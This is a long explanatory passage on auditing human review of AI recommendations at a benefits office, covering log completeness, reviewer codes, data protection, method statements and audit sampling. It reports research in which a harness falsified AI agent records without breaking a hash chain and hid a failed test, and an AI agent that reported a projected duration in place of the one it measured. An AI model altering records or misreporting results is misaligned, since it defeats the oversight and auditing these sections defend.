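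This works only if every case gets a number. Theodoro simulated lost records and used the gaps between surviving numbers to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken. When records were lost one at a time, the estimate's 95% interval contained the true total in 94% of trials. When 5% of the actions bypassed the counter, the interval contained the true total in only 0.2% of trials, and when records were lost in blocks of 12, it never did. The office can look up the last number issued, so it doesn't have to estimate the total. But that number won't reveal a claim that never entered the numbered queue.

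For that it needs a count from another source. In another of Zhao's constructed examples, an agent's signed log passes every check but lists three external emails, while the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The benefits office could compare its log with the records of the contractor that prints its decision letters. If every decision on a live claim produces one letter, the contractor should have records of 12,000 letters, and the 400 log entries without a letter should be exactly the seeded cases. This match would also confirm that no seeded decision was mailed.

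The office should match individual claims as well as totals, since one missing record and one invented record cancel out in a total. A letter without a log entry points to an omission. A log entry for a live claim with no matching letter may point to a fabrication or a printer fault. A letter proves that someone or something made a decision, but not that a person reviewed it.

If no complete count of decisions exists, two incomplete logs can be used to estimate the total. Suppose 300 decisions appear in both logs, 30 appear only in the first, and 20 appear only in the second. If records go missing from each log independently, about 30 × 20 ÷ 300 = 2 decisions are missing from both, which brings the estimated total to 352. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

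The independence condition is demanding. Theodoro tested the method on a working system by repeatedly shutting down the components that forward the logs. When the estimate compared those logs with the final state of the data, its 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. If another 23 runs that Theodoro excluded for technical faults count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the 90% pass mark set in advance. An estimate from the two activity logs alone succeeded in 10 of the 277 runs because the same outage had hit both logs, so two logs on the same server are a poor check on each other.

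### Logs written by the system under examination

At the benefits office, the software that reviewers use also records what they did. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies how far an outsider can rely on this kind of record when it covers AI agents that write code. A program called a harness runs such an agent, passing messages between the AI model and its tools, and also writes the record of the run. The researchers had AI models examine the source code of 16 harnesses and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness itself.

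They then made one harness falsify its own record as it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The harness sealed its records with a hash chain, and the chain still verified in all 28 runs.

Records can also be incomplete without any sabotage. In one set of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran exactly as released, left tool calls the model had made out of the record in 19 runs. When the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection, leaving a finished record in which nothing looked wrong.

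Careful reading is a weak safeguard against altered records. The researchers altered each of 115 records in one place and mixed them with the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. Two AI models identified 49% of the altered records. A third identified 85%, but it also suspected 42% of the originals. An auditor who reads the benefits office's log and finds it convincing has therefore learned little about whether it is true.

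A second record worked much better. A separate process, which the harness couldn't alter, logged the messages to and from the model, the programs that started and the files that changed. The researchers checked this record and the harness's against each other. In the strictest test, where they fixed the comparison rules before the records existed, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. An earlier test shows why the timing of the rules mattered. With the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 clean records. After they read the records and added more exceptions, it flagged one.

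Where the second record is captured also matters. In a further experiment, a modified harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached either the model or the record. The message log contained the same false result. In all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, only the part of the ledger that tracked the programs themselves exposed the false result. The benefits office could face the same problem if its software displayed and logged the same wrong income figure. An auditor would then have to check the claimant's original documents.

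The study covers short programming tasks, and the researchers ran three of the five harnesses with every confirmation answered in advance, so it contains no evidence about human approvals. It also assumes that whoever runs the second ledger is honest. To test that assumption, Dai and colleagues obtained the AI company's copies of 708 exchanges with the model, and all matched the ledger. For the benefits office, the equivalent of those copies is a record that the office can't edit, such as the printing contractor's. A second log kept in the office's own IT department would guard against faulty software, but not against dishonesty by the office.

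### How long to keep the records

A good review record contains a lot of personal data, because the office has to keep details of the claimant's income, family and perhaps health to show what the reviewer saw. However, the data protection principle of minimisation requires the office to keep no more than it needs. The six-month legal minimum for logs is too short for an annual audit, but keeping every document for ten years would be hard to justify.

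The office should keep different records for different lengths of time. The seeded cases have invented claimants, so only the reviewer codes raise a privacy question, and the office can keep these cases in full for years. It should keep the 400 live claims in the independent re-review in full until an auditor has finished with them. For the other live claims, it could delete its own review copies of the documents once the time for appeals has passed, and keep the short review record and a hash of each document. If a claimant later produces a document, the hash will show whether it is the one the reviewer saw.

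*Mandato* describes such hashes as a way to minimise data, but they have two drawbacks. Anyone can guess short contents, such as "approve" or "refuse", by hashing every possibility, so the software should add a long random number to each item before hashing it. And nobody can re-perform a review from a hash once the record itself is deleted. The office should also build the chain from the records' hashes, not their full text, because otherwise the first lawful deletion would make the chain impossible to verify.

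### Snapshots and live databases

A figure from a live database may be impossible to recompute a month later, as the 360 overrides that became 300 illustrate. The simplest solution is for the office to take a snapshot on the extraction date, saving a read-only copy of the data behind each published figure and lodging its hash outside the office. The copy should be a file that people can sort and search. In its requirements for copies of system data, PIC/S states that "Flat and locked files are not acceptable". If the override log were a PDF, an auditor would have to retype it before checking any totals.

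Snapshots also have drawbacks. Each one duplicates personal data, so it should contain only the fields that the calculation uses and have its own deletion date. It also preserves any mistakes in the data at that moment. An append-only log, in which every change is a new dated entry, avoids most of the duplication because an auditor can use it to reconstruct the database as it stood on any day. But reconstruction takes more skill than opening a snapshot file, and it works only if the log is complete.

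The office would do best to keep a small snapshot for each published figure and the log for everything else. If a late correction changes a result, the office can publish the new figure with a new extraction date and keep the old snapshot. An outsider can then recompute both figures and see which records account for the difference.

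## Identifying reviewers by code instead of by name

The benefits office's review record identifies each reviewer only by a code, such as R07, which stays the same throughout the quarter.

### What the average hides

Sorting the results for the seeded errors by code gives this split:

| Reviewers | Seeded errors each | Caught by each | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight reviewers | 20 | 16 | 80% |
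| Two reviewers | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| All ten together | 200 in total | 130 in total | 65% |

In full review, eight of the office's ten reviewers catch four in five wrong recommendations and the other two catch one in twenty, so nobody has a catch rate near 65%. The office estimated that about 240 wrong recommendations on live claims went into full review. If all ten reviewers took equal shares, the two weak ones received 48 of these and missed about 46, which is more than the 38 or so that the other eight missed out of 192.

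This gap is too large to be bad luck. If every reviewer's true catch rate were 65%, the chance that a given reviewer would catch one or none of 20 errors would be roughly one in 30 million. Smaller gaps mean little, though. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so the office has no good reason to rank someone who caught 17 above someone who caught 14. The eight scores here are identical to keep the arithmetic simple. In a real file, scores would vary even among equally good reviewers, and an auditor who found eight identical scores should ask why.

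Codes can also change the explanation for a bad result. Reviewers caught 75% of seeded errors before the provider updated the review screen on 20 February and 50% afterwards, which suggests that the new screen caused the decline. But suppose the two weak reviewers, the trainees whom someone wanted to drop from the count, started work after the update, so that all 40 of their seeded errors fell in that period. The other eight reviewers would then have caught 90 of 120 errors (75%) before the update and 38 of 40 (95%) after it, and the office would have been wrong to blame the screen.

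### Why 200 seeded cases count as about 24

If the 200 results were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the catch rate would run from about 58% to 71%, using the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions. But results from the same reviewer resemble each other, so another miss by a trainee who has already missed ten errors in a row adds little information.

The intraclass correlation measures how much results from the same reviewer resemble each other. It compares the variation between reviewers with the variation within each reviewer's results. It is zero if two results from one reviewer are no more alike than results from two different reviewers, and one if each reviewer catches either everything or nothing.

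Eight reviewers are 0.15 above the average of 0.65, and two are 0.60 below it. With 20 cases each and ten reviewers, the variation between reviewers is:

20 × (8 × 0.15² + 2 × 0.60²) ÷ (10 − 1) = 2.0

The variation within reviewers comes from the mix of catches and misses in each person's results:

20 × (8 × 0.80 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (200 − 10) ≈ 0.145

The intraclass correlation is therefore:

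(2.0 − 0.145) ÷ (2.0 + 19 × 0.145) ≈ 0.39

The next step is the design effect, the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of the catch rate:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.39 ≈ 8.4

Dividing 200 by 8.4 gives an effective sample of about 24, so the seeded test carries about as much information as 24 independent cases. The same Wilson formula applied to 24 cases gives an interval of roughly 45% to 81%, which includes the office's pass mark of 80%.

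Ten reviewers are too few for this approximation to be reliable, especially when two of them account for most of the variation. A cruder method, which treats the ten individual catch rates as ten data points and uses a formula for small samples, gives an interval of about 42% to 88%. The office should publish this wider interval or at least say that its own interval may be too narrow.

Giving each reviewer more seeded errors would barely help. With 40 instead of 20 and the same correlation, the effective sample would rise from about 24 to about 25. The office would need more reviewers, which a small office may not have.

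The wide interval suits a supervisor who wants to know how other reviewers from the same pool would perform, for example after staff turnover. To judge how these ten people performed last quarter, the supervisor needs the narrower range of about 60% to 70%, which reflects chance alone, with the same ten people doing the same shares of the work. The office should say which purpose its interval is for, because both intervals can be calculated from the same data.

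### How to make a code

Creating the codes by hashing staff numbers is a mistake, though it is the obvious method. A hash can't be run backwards, but an attacker can hash all 10,000 possible four-digit staff numbers and look for a match, as with short log entries. *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* (2019), a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, uses months of birth to illustrate the problem. Its toy formula turns June into 301, and an attacker who sees 301 can find June by running the formula on all twelve months.

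A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation. The attacker still knows every possible staff number but can't work out the codes without the key. Guasconi, Angelidis and Drogkaris (2022), in *Deploying Pseudonymisation Techniques*, call this approach robust and regard a plain hash as weak. The key has to be long and random, or an attacker can try every possible key. The office also has to restrict access to the software that uses the key. If an internal web page turned any staff number into a code, a curious colleague could enter the numbers one by one and learn every reviewer's code.

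Shortening the codes for convenience could also cause different reviewers' results to be merged. If the office kept only two digits of each keyed hash, there would be about a 37% chance that at least two of its ten reviewers would share a code. For a team this small, a list of randomly assigned codes is simpler and just as good, as long as the office protects the list as carefully as it would protect the hash key. It shouldn't assign the codes alphabetically or by starting date, and a code such as "T-09" for a trainee would reveal too much about the reviewer.

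### Who holds the key

The key holder is the person who can turn codes back into names, using a key or a list. This shouldn't be the reviewers' manager, who sets their targets and may decide on their contracts, or the analyst who calculates the figures. *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* describes an arrangement in which an outside party creates the codes, and a variation in which several parties can reverse them only by acting together. The benefits office could divide the key between its internal auditors and the staff representatives, so neither could look someone up alone. Some IT staff would still see who logged in, so the arrangement mainly controls what leaves the claims system.

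The supervisory authority doesn't need the key either, because it can ask for only the names it needs. The ENISA report warns that giving an authority the key, instead of only the data it is entitled to, may breach the principle of data minimisation.

The key holder needs written rules for when to use the key. *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, offers a model. In its example, a company's quality-control division checks an app's medical advice using coded data. If a patient has received wrong advice, the division sends the code and a warning to another team, which identifies the patient and passes the warning on. At the benefits office, an analyst who sees that a reviewer caught one error in 20 could likewise send the code to the key holder, who would arrange training. A colleague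 could recheck that reviewer's live claims by code, without learning the name. To stop managers from asking for a name whenever a reviewer is inconvenient, the rules should set the score that triggers a lookup and require a log of every lookup.

### How long a code should last

Guasconi and colleagues distinguish three policies: one code for a person everywhere, one code within a limited scope, and a new code every time. A new code for every case would make it impossible to compare reviewers. New codes each quarter would allow the calculation above but prevent outsiders from following a reviewer from one quarter to the next. If two reviewers caught 5% of errors in the first quarter and two caught 5% in the second, nobody outside could tell whether the office had failed to retrain the same pair or had hired two more.

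A permanent code lets auditors follow a reviewer from one quarter to the next, but anyone who identifies the reviewer once can then read years of that reviewer's results. The office could keep permanent codes in the file it holds for auditors and use new codes in each file it sends elsewhere. The key holder could match the codes from two quarters when an auditor needs it. This makes the key holder's work harder but limits the damage from one leaked file.

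### How colleagues can identify a reviewer anyway

A code does little to hide a reviewer's identity from someone who knows the office. If only one person worked on Saturday 7 February, any colleague who remembers the rota can tell whose code is on that day's decisions. Because each reviewer keeps the same code, that colleague can then find the rest of the person's results. The time stamps also show when each reviewer took a break. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) makes the same point about taxis, where location data that a company collects to plan routes also reveal the drivers' performance and breaks.

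Totals can be just as revealing. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total, while an internal report shows that it has six engineers and that a team of five of them earns €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Suppose the benefits office has nine reviewers at its headquarters and one at a branch. If it reports 130 catches out of 200 overall and 129 out of 180 at headquarters, readers can subtract to get the branch reviewer's score of 1 out of 20.

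Colleagues can identify people from the split in the table above even without codes. Everyone in the office knows who the two trainees are, and the trainees' scores stand out, so a colleague can infer all ten results.

The office can reduce the risk by replacing the exact start and end times of a review with its length in minutes, and the date with the week. It should keep the software version in each record, because the 20 February update fell on a Friday and the week alone would not show whether a review came before or after it. The exact times would still be in the protected original if an auditor needed to check them.

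Grouping reviewers protects them better than coding does but hides far more information. Suppose the office reports results for two groups of five. If each group contains one trainee, both groups caught 65 of 100 errors. Anyone analysing only the grouped data would see no sign of clustering and would again calculate the misleading interval of 58% to 71%. If both trainees are in the same group, the rates are 50% and 80%, which reveals a problem but not that two people caused it.

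For a team of ten, restricting who sees the detailed file is better than making it less precise for everyone. The supervisor and auditor should receive the results by code, and the public should receive the overall rates and the wider interval. This conflicts with the office's plan, which promised to publish a breakdown by reviewer code. The office should give the supervisor the full breakdown for this quarter, say publicly that it is withholding the breakdown from publication to protect staff, and correct the next plan before the period starts.

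Whoever receives the coded file should not have access to the rota. The EDPB's draft guidelines on pseudonymisation use the term "pseudonymisation domain" for the environment in which nobody should be able to attribute the data to individuals, according to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*. The domain covers people and procedures as well as computer systems.

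### Checking that codes stand for real people

An office that wanted to improve its average could invent an eleventh reviewer with excellent results, or let software approve claims under a former employee's login. The coded file would look normal in either case, but an auditor can detect this by asking for the names behind some of the codes.

Before the quarter starts, the office files a hash of the code list with the supervisor, including a long random number in the hashed data so that nobody can guess the names. It files a new hash whenever someone joins. This stops the office from reassigning a weak or fictitious reviewer's code to a well-qualified employee once the audit begins. The auditor picks the codes, because the office would be tempted to offer its best reviewers, and the key holder reveals only those names. The auditor can recompute the hash to confirm that the list hasn't changed,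 preferably on the key holder's premises so that the other names stay there.

For each name, the auditor checks payroll records to see whether the person worked for the office at the time, and training records to see whether they qualified before their first live claim. Comparing the rota with the decision times can reveal approvals recorded while a reviewer was on holiday. The auditor also interviews the person without a manager present and asks them to work through a claim like those in the file. Few people will remember a particular claim from February, so forgetting one is not evidence of fraud, but never having seen the review screen could be.

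If two of ten codes were fictitious, an auditor who checked three at random would miss both 47% of the time. With a team this small, checking all ten is hardly more work, though the auditor then learns everyone's score. In a larger office, the auditor could take a random sample and add the codes with the best and worst results. At the benefits office, an auditor who did this would check both trainees and learn whether they had started on live claims before finishing their training.

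The auditor should also pick names from the rota and ask for their codes. A reviewer whose results the office deleted has no code in the file, so an auditor who starts from the file would never find them. This check can also reveal whether one person has two codes. If people can have more than one code, two codes on a match aren't evidence that two people verified it. That would matter a great deal for remote biometric identification, where the European Commission's text of Article 14 requires two people to verify a match separately.

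### What data protection law requires

Data are pseudonymous if someone can link them back to a person using additional information, such as a key, and anonymous only if identification is no longer realistically likely. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers pseudonymous data but exempts anonymous data. The EDPB's draft says organisations should not call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if individuals are still identifiable, though the exemption may tempt an office to describe its coded file as anonymous.

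The Court of Justice of the European Union complicated matters in September 2025 with its ruling in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the SRB replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them, and passed some of the comments to the audit firm Deloitte. Some of the commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

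*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (CJEU, 2025) reports the Court's holding that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If a recipient has no realistic way to identify anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the data were personal for the SRB when it collected them, so it had to tell those people about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court sent the case back to the lower court, so its ruling did not settle the whole dispute. The Court applied the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the EDPB uses the same reasoning in its guidance on the GDPR.

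For the benefits office, the coded results are clearly personal data, because its key holder can name every reviewer. The office should tell reviewers before testing starts that it will measure their performance and pass coded results to an auditor and the supervisor. It can probably do this without revealing which cases are seeded. The Court also treated personal opinions as closely linked to the people who hold them, so a reviewer's written reason for an override is probably the reviewer's personal data as well as the claimant's.

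Under the judgment, the auditor and supervisor are unlikely to be able to treat the file as anonymous. An auditor who can ask the key holder for names can easily identify people. If the auditor processes the data on the office's behalf, the EDPB says anonymity is judged from the office's perspective anyway. A supervisor may have legal power to obtain the names, and the EDPB counts legal access to identifying information as a means reasonably likely to be used. A contract that forbids the auditor to identify anyone is worth having, but the EDPB doesn't treat it as equal to a legal prohibition.

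A researcher who receives only heavily grouped figures has a stronger case that the data is anonymous. Even then, the EDPB warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motivation to identify people, which is hard to prove and can change. Some of this guidance may also change. The anonymisation guidelines were a draft open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), and the EDPB's 2025 guidelines on pseudonymisation predate the judgment.

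Workplace monitoring law adds requirements that vary by country. Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states set specific rules for employees' data. In Germany, works councils in companies and staff councils in public offices have a say over technical systems that monitor employees' performance. Tracking seeded test results by reviewer code is performance monitoring in the ordinary sense, so an office should agree on the purpose and limits of the testing with staff representatives before the first test.

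The AI Act requires logs for remote biometric identification to identify the people who verify a match. A code seems to meet the purpose of this rule if a key holder can reliably turn it into a name, but a cautious organisation would still ask its regulator before relying on one.

### Whether reviewers should be named

There is a serious case for using names. A benefits reviewer can cut off someone's income, and the person affected may reasonably want to know who did it. Reviewers may also check more carefully if their own name is on the decision. With codes, an office can more easily note that a reviewer misses 19 errors out of 20 and do nothing about it, and outsiders must rely on the key holder to confirm that a reviewer exists.

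Publishing names with scores would cause other problems. Reviewers who fear public blame for missed errors have a reason to reject anything doubtful, which raises the catch rate but delays or distorts correct decisions. They may also stop admitting when they were unsure or lacked time, which is information that auditors need. A public list could also expose staff to harassment from people angry about benefits decisions.

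Blame also depends on why a reviewer failed. At the benefits office, the two people who missed nearly everything were both trainees, so whoever put them on live claims is at least as responsible as they are. Publishing the trainees' names would direct attention to the wrong people. If an experienced reviewer failed while equally trained colleagues with the same workload did well, the case for holding that reviewer responsible would be stronger. The coded results help distinguish these cases, and the key holder can still identify the reviewer if discipline is justified.

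The best compromise is to use codes when reporting reviewers' performance and names when establishing who is responsible for a decision. An appeal body or court should be able to learn who decided a particular claim. The office should also publicly name the managers who set the workload, approved the training and signed the report, much as some AI developers name the people who are responsible for major safety decisions. These managers have more influence over the catch rate than any single reviewer.

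Codes alone won't protect reviewers from unfair treatment. The EDPB defines identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which doesn't require a name. A manager could tell the scheduling software to stop giving work to R09 without learning who R09 is. The office also needs a rule on what managers may do with the scores, and it should agree that rule with staff before anyone is scored.

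## Describing the method and having an outsider repeat it

The benefits office can give an outsider its file of seeded cases, but the file doesn't show how the office got a catch rate of 65% from those records. The method statement should explain this clearly enough for a competent stranger to get the same figure without contacting the office.

### What a method statement contains

The office could report that "regular quality tests in the first quarter confirmed that our trained reviewers identify most errors in the AI's recommendations." This is true, since they identified 130 out of 200. It would also be true if they had identified 101 out of 200, or 128 out of 160 after someone had excluded the two trainees. An outsider could not repeat the test from this description and would have trouble proving the claim wrong.

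A repeatable description of the same figure fits on about a page:

| Item | The office's entry |
|---|---|
| Source systems | The review log, for decisions; the test register, a separate file that lists the seeded cases and their right answers |
| Extraction query | All log entries from 1 January to 31 March 2026 whose serial numbers are in the test register; run on 1 April 2026; full text attached |
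| Data dictionary | "Caught" means that the reviewer rejected a wrong recommendation or changed its outcome or amount; a new reason for the same outcome doesn't count |
| Code | The script that counts the cases and calculates the rate, with its version and the software it needs |
| Sampling rule | Software assigned 20 seeded errors to each of the ten reviewers at random, all in full review |
| Right answer | Two people solved each case separately before it entered the queue; the office used only cases on which they agreed |
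| Exclusions | None; all 200 cases have a recorded decision |
| Uncertainty | About 42% to 88%, allowing for differences between reviewers |
| Known faults | No test of bulk confirmation; new review screen on 20 February (75% caught before, 50% after) |
| Changes since the last report | None, because this is the first |

The data dictionary matters because small differences in definitions can change a rate substantially. In 2012, the US food benefits programme SNAP raised the threshold for counting a payment error from $25 to $50, so its published error rate no longer included errors between the two amounts.

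The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates every year how much benefit it pays wrongly. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) covers most of the items in the table, although it concerns errors in claims, not human review of AI. It names the database that holds the results and gives the sample size for each benefit, 13,043 claims in all. It also reports that DWP had used the wrong expenditure figure for the State Pension a year earlier, which overstated the money lost. DWP changed how it treats claimants who fail to send evidence, and restated the previous year's figures so that readers could compare the two years. The change lowered that year's estimate of fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, by £130 million.

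The note also counts the cases that staff selected and then abandoned, and gives the reasons. For Disability Living Allowance, it reports an abandonment rate of 43%, dividing 516 abandoned cases by 1,198 reviewed ones. As a share of all 1,714 cases, the rate is 30%, which readers can calculate only because DWP published both counts. Staff abandoned 475 of the 516 because the department had recently acted on the claim or planned to, so the estimate mostly describes claims without recent attention. Those claims may contain more or fewer errors than the rest.

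*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this much detail helps someone repeat a result in machine-learning research. AI agents tried to reproduce 1,029 results from 36 papers. They succeeded in 76.4% of attempts on average with only the code the researchers had released, and in 92.6% with a package of repaired code, software setup, launch scripts and a written guide. The weakest agent gained 23.2 percentage points and the strongest 5.5, so the package made success depend less on the checker's skill. In a smaller test, removing the guide lowered the success rate by 3.8 points and removing the repaired code lowered it by 5.2, which suggests that an office should supply both.

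In one of the failures, a paper didn't specify how to combine four measurements, and an agent reported their sum, 60, instead of their average, 15. Similarly, an outsider could calculate the catch rate by pooling all the cases or by averaging the ten reviewers' rates. The two methods agree here only because every reviewer had 20 seeded errors.

### How the office decides what the right answer was

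The office settles the right answers to seeded cases in advance, but someone has to work out the right answers to live claims afterwards. A recommendation can be right according to the file but wrong in fact. If a claimant hid a job and the AI recommended approval, for example, no reviewer could have caught the error from the papers. DWP staff separate such cases by first checking the case papers for the department's own mistakes, and then interviewing the claimant to find errors and fraud on the claimant's side. The benefits office should judge its reviewers against the file as they saw it.

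Two assessors did this for the 400 live claims in the independent re-review. Each decided every claim separately, without seeing the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's decision or the other assessor's answer. The office then compared their decisions with the AI's:

| | Assessor B: AI wrong | Assessor B: AI right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A: AI wrong | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Assessor A: AI right | 12 | 352 | 364 |
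| Total | 36 | 364 | 400 |

The assessors agreed on 376 of 400 claims, or 94%, but high agreement is easy to reach when the AI is usually right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

Each assessor called the AI wrong in 9% of claims and right in 91%. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would have agreed this often:

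0.09 × 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.836

Chance therefore accounts for 83.6% agreement, which leaves 16.4 points for the assessors to gain by judging the claims well. They gained 10.4 of them:

kappa = (0.94 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.63

A kappa of one means perfect agreement, and zero means agreement no better than chance. The gap between the 94% agreement and the kappa of 0.63 comes from the 352 claims on which both assessors found the AI right. At least one assessor found an error in the other 48 claims, and they agreed on only half of those. This 50% agreement rate is more informative than the 94% because the office wants to know about errors.

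Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on how common errors are. If the AI had been wrong in half the claims and the assessors had still disagreed on 24, agreement would again be 94% but kappa would be 0.88. Offices with different error rates therefore shouldn't compare kappas, and a supervisor shouldn't set one pass mark for all of them. Publishing the four counts in the table avoids the problem.

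A third person, the adjudicator, then decided the 24 disputed claims and found the AI wrong in 8. Adding these to the 24 agreed errors gives 32 errors, the basis for the office's estimate of 8%. The estimate would have been 6% if the adjudicator had always sided with the AI, and 12% if they had always sided against it. The largest share of errors that reviewers could have caught, 38% on the office's figures, would then be 50% or 25%, respectively. Disagreement about what counts as an error therefore affects the results here about as much as chance in sampling does, but an ordinary margin of error doesn't include that disagreement.

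### Why nobody should re-examine only the errors

Giving the adjudicator the 24 agreed errors as well, to confirm that they are errors, could make the reported error rate too low. Something similar happened in SNAP, where US states check a sample of their own cases and federal staff check some of those again. In *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (2015), USDA OIG, the inspector general of the US Department of Agriculture, found that states were giving extra scrutiny to the cases in which their own checkers had found an error. One state sent 53 such cases to a committee, which reduced or removed the error in 16. The state's reported error rate fell from 3.45% to 2.91%.

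Some of those second looks may have reached a fair result. In one case, a checker who had found an overpayment went back to the recipient and asked about prescription costs, which would offset it. But nobody searched as hard for missing income in the cases that seemed correct, so nearly all the corrections lowered the reported rate. In seven states that hired consultants to advise on these methods, the reported rate fell by an average of 55% from the year before to the year after. The agency that runs SNAP objected that other improvements might explain the falls. The inspector general accepted that other factors may have contributed but found no evidence that they had caused such sudden drops. In later testimony, USDA OIG concluded that "confidence cannot be placed" in the reported rate.

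At the benefits office, an adjudicator who overturned four of the 24 agreed errors would lower the estimate from 8% to 7%. If the assessors had also missed errors in 1% of the 352 claims they both passed, those three or four errors would roughly offset that drop, but nobody would have looked for them. The office should mix the disputed claims with a random sample of the claims both assessors passed and those both marked as errors, and not tell the adjudicator which is which.

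### The auditor's work in order

Before examining the data, the auditor should write down the planned tests and the size of error that would matter. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of the largest online platforms, requires this and also requires the audit report to describe any later change to the methods. The office followed the same practice when it fixed its plan in December.

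The first job is to reconcile the office's totals with a source the office doesn't control, such as the printing contractor's count of 12,000 decision letters, because every later step depends on the file being correct. DWP's State Pension mistake was to multiply a sound error rate by the wrong expenditure figure. Anyone who repeated the calculation from the department's own inputs would have got the same wrong answer.

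Next, the auditor recomputes the figures on their own computer. Ideally, they write a fresh formula from the data dictionary before running the office's script. If the two results differ, either the script has a bug or the description is ambiguous, and the office needs to know which. Even a match isn't conclusive. Wang and colleagues found an AI agent that had measured a duration of 32.5 seconds but reported 206, a projection it had substituted for the measurement. Both its measured and projected durations fell within the range that counted as a successful reproduction, so the substitution was visible only in the records of what the agent had run.

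The auditor then draws a sample of claims and has a benefits specialist review them again without seeing the first decision. Under the Commission's rules for platforms, the audited company may not interfere with the sample, and the auditor must justify its size and method. At the benefits office, the sample should include some of the 400 re-reviewed claims to test the assessors, and some of the 360 overrides, which nobody has checked yet. SNAP does this on a large scale. According to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, states review 50,000 cases a year and federal staff review about half of them again.

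The auditor then runs a new seeded test, with cases the auditor wrote and dates the managers don't know. Suppose reviewers catch 55 of 100 new errors, down from 65% on the office's own cases. Chance alone could produce a gap of about 12 points between two tests of these sizes, so the drop doesn't prove that the office's cases were too easy. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a drop would count against the office.

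The auditor interviews reviewers last, so that the questions can cover whatever the earlier steps turned up. The auditor might ask whether anyone knew which week the test cases would arrive, whether there is a daily target, and what happens to a reviewer who overrides a lot. The answers can help explain a catch rate, though they can't establish it, and staff sometimes know exactly what is wrong. In three of the eight states that the SNAP audit covered, quality-control staff opposed the consultants' methods, and a supervisor in one state worried that the methods biased the results.

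### What 59 clean records show

In part of the audit, the auditor checks individual records against the claim file, the decision letter and the rota, and counts any mismatch as a fault. The auditor can't check all 12,000 live records by hand, so they need to know how much a sample with no faults proves.

Suppose 5% of the records are faulty. A record drawn at random then has a 95% chance of being clean, and the chance that 59 in a row are clean is:

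0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If 5% or more of the records were faulty, a random sample of 59 would contain no faults less than one time in 20. An auditor who finds no faults in such a sample can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the fault rate is below about 5%. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, because the chance of finding no faults at a 5% fault rate is 0.051.

This is weaker than it sounds, since 5% of 12,000 records is 600. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would need 299 clean records. Random sampling is also a poor way to find a few forgeries. If someone had invented 12 of the 12,000 records, a sample of 59 would miss all of them 94% of the time. A targeted search, such as one for approvals made during a reviewer's holiday, is much more likely to find them.

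A single fault among the 59 records raises the limit from 5% to about 8%. Drawing more records until the percentage looks better would invalidate the calculation, which assumes a sample size fixed in advance. A plan that allows one fault and still supports the 5% limit needs 93 records from the start.

The sample also has to come from the right group. Of 59 records drawn from the whole log, about 44 would be bulk confirmations and only 15 would be full reviews. Fifteen clean records support a limit of about 18%, so an auditor who wants to draw a useful conclusion about full reviews should sample 59 records from each group.

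The auditor can use the same formula to address the largest gap in the office's own evidence, which is how often reviewers catch errors when they confirm recommendations in bulk. Once the office has shown that it can block the resulting decisions, the auditor could plant 30 wrong recommendations in the lists that reviewers confirm this way. If reviewers confirm all 30, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that bulk confirmation catches fewer than one error in ten.

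The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the number of cases in it and hardly at all on the share of the records it covers. Even so, people often object that such samples cover a tiny share. The agency that runs SNAP complained that its inspector general had reviewed 80 cases out of 8,936 and 60 out of 3,167, and the inspector general correctly replied that the selection was random. But samples of 60 or 80 are still small, and for a rate near 50% they leave a margin of error of 11 to 13 points.

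### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors use "assurance" to mean the confidence that their report should give its readers. The international standard for assurance on most subjects other than financial accounts is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It defines two levels of assurance.

With reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to give a positive opinion, such as: "In our opinion, the office has stated its catch rate correctly, in all material respects, under its published method." Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, partly because auditors test samples and rely on judgement. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and words the conclusion in the negative: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the catch rate is materially misstated." The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ*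 (2025), which explains the same two levels for sustainability reports, describes limited assurance as "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance.

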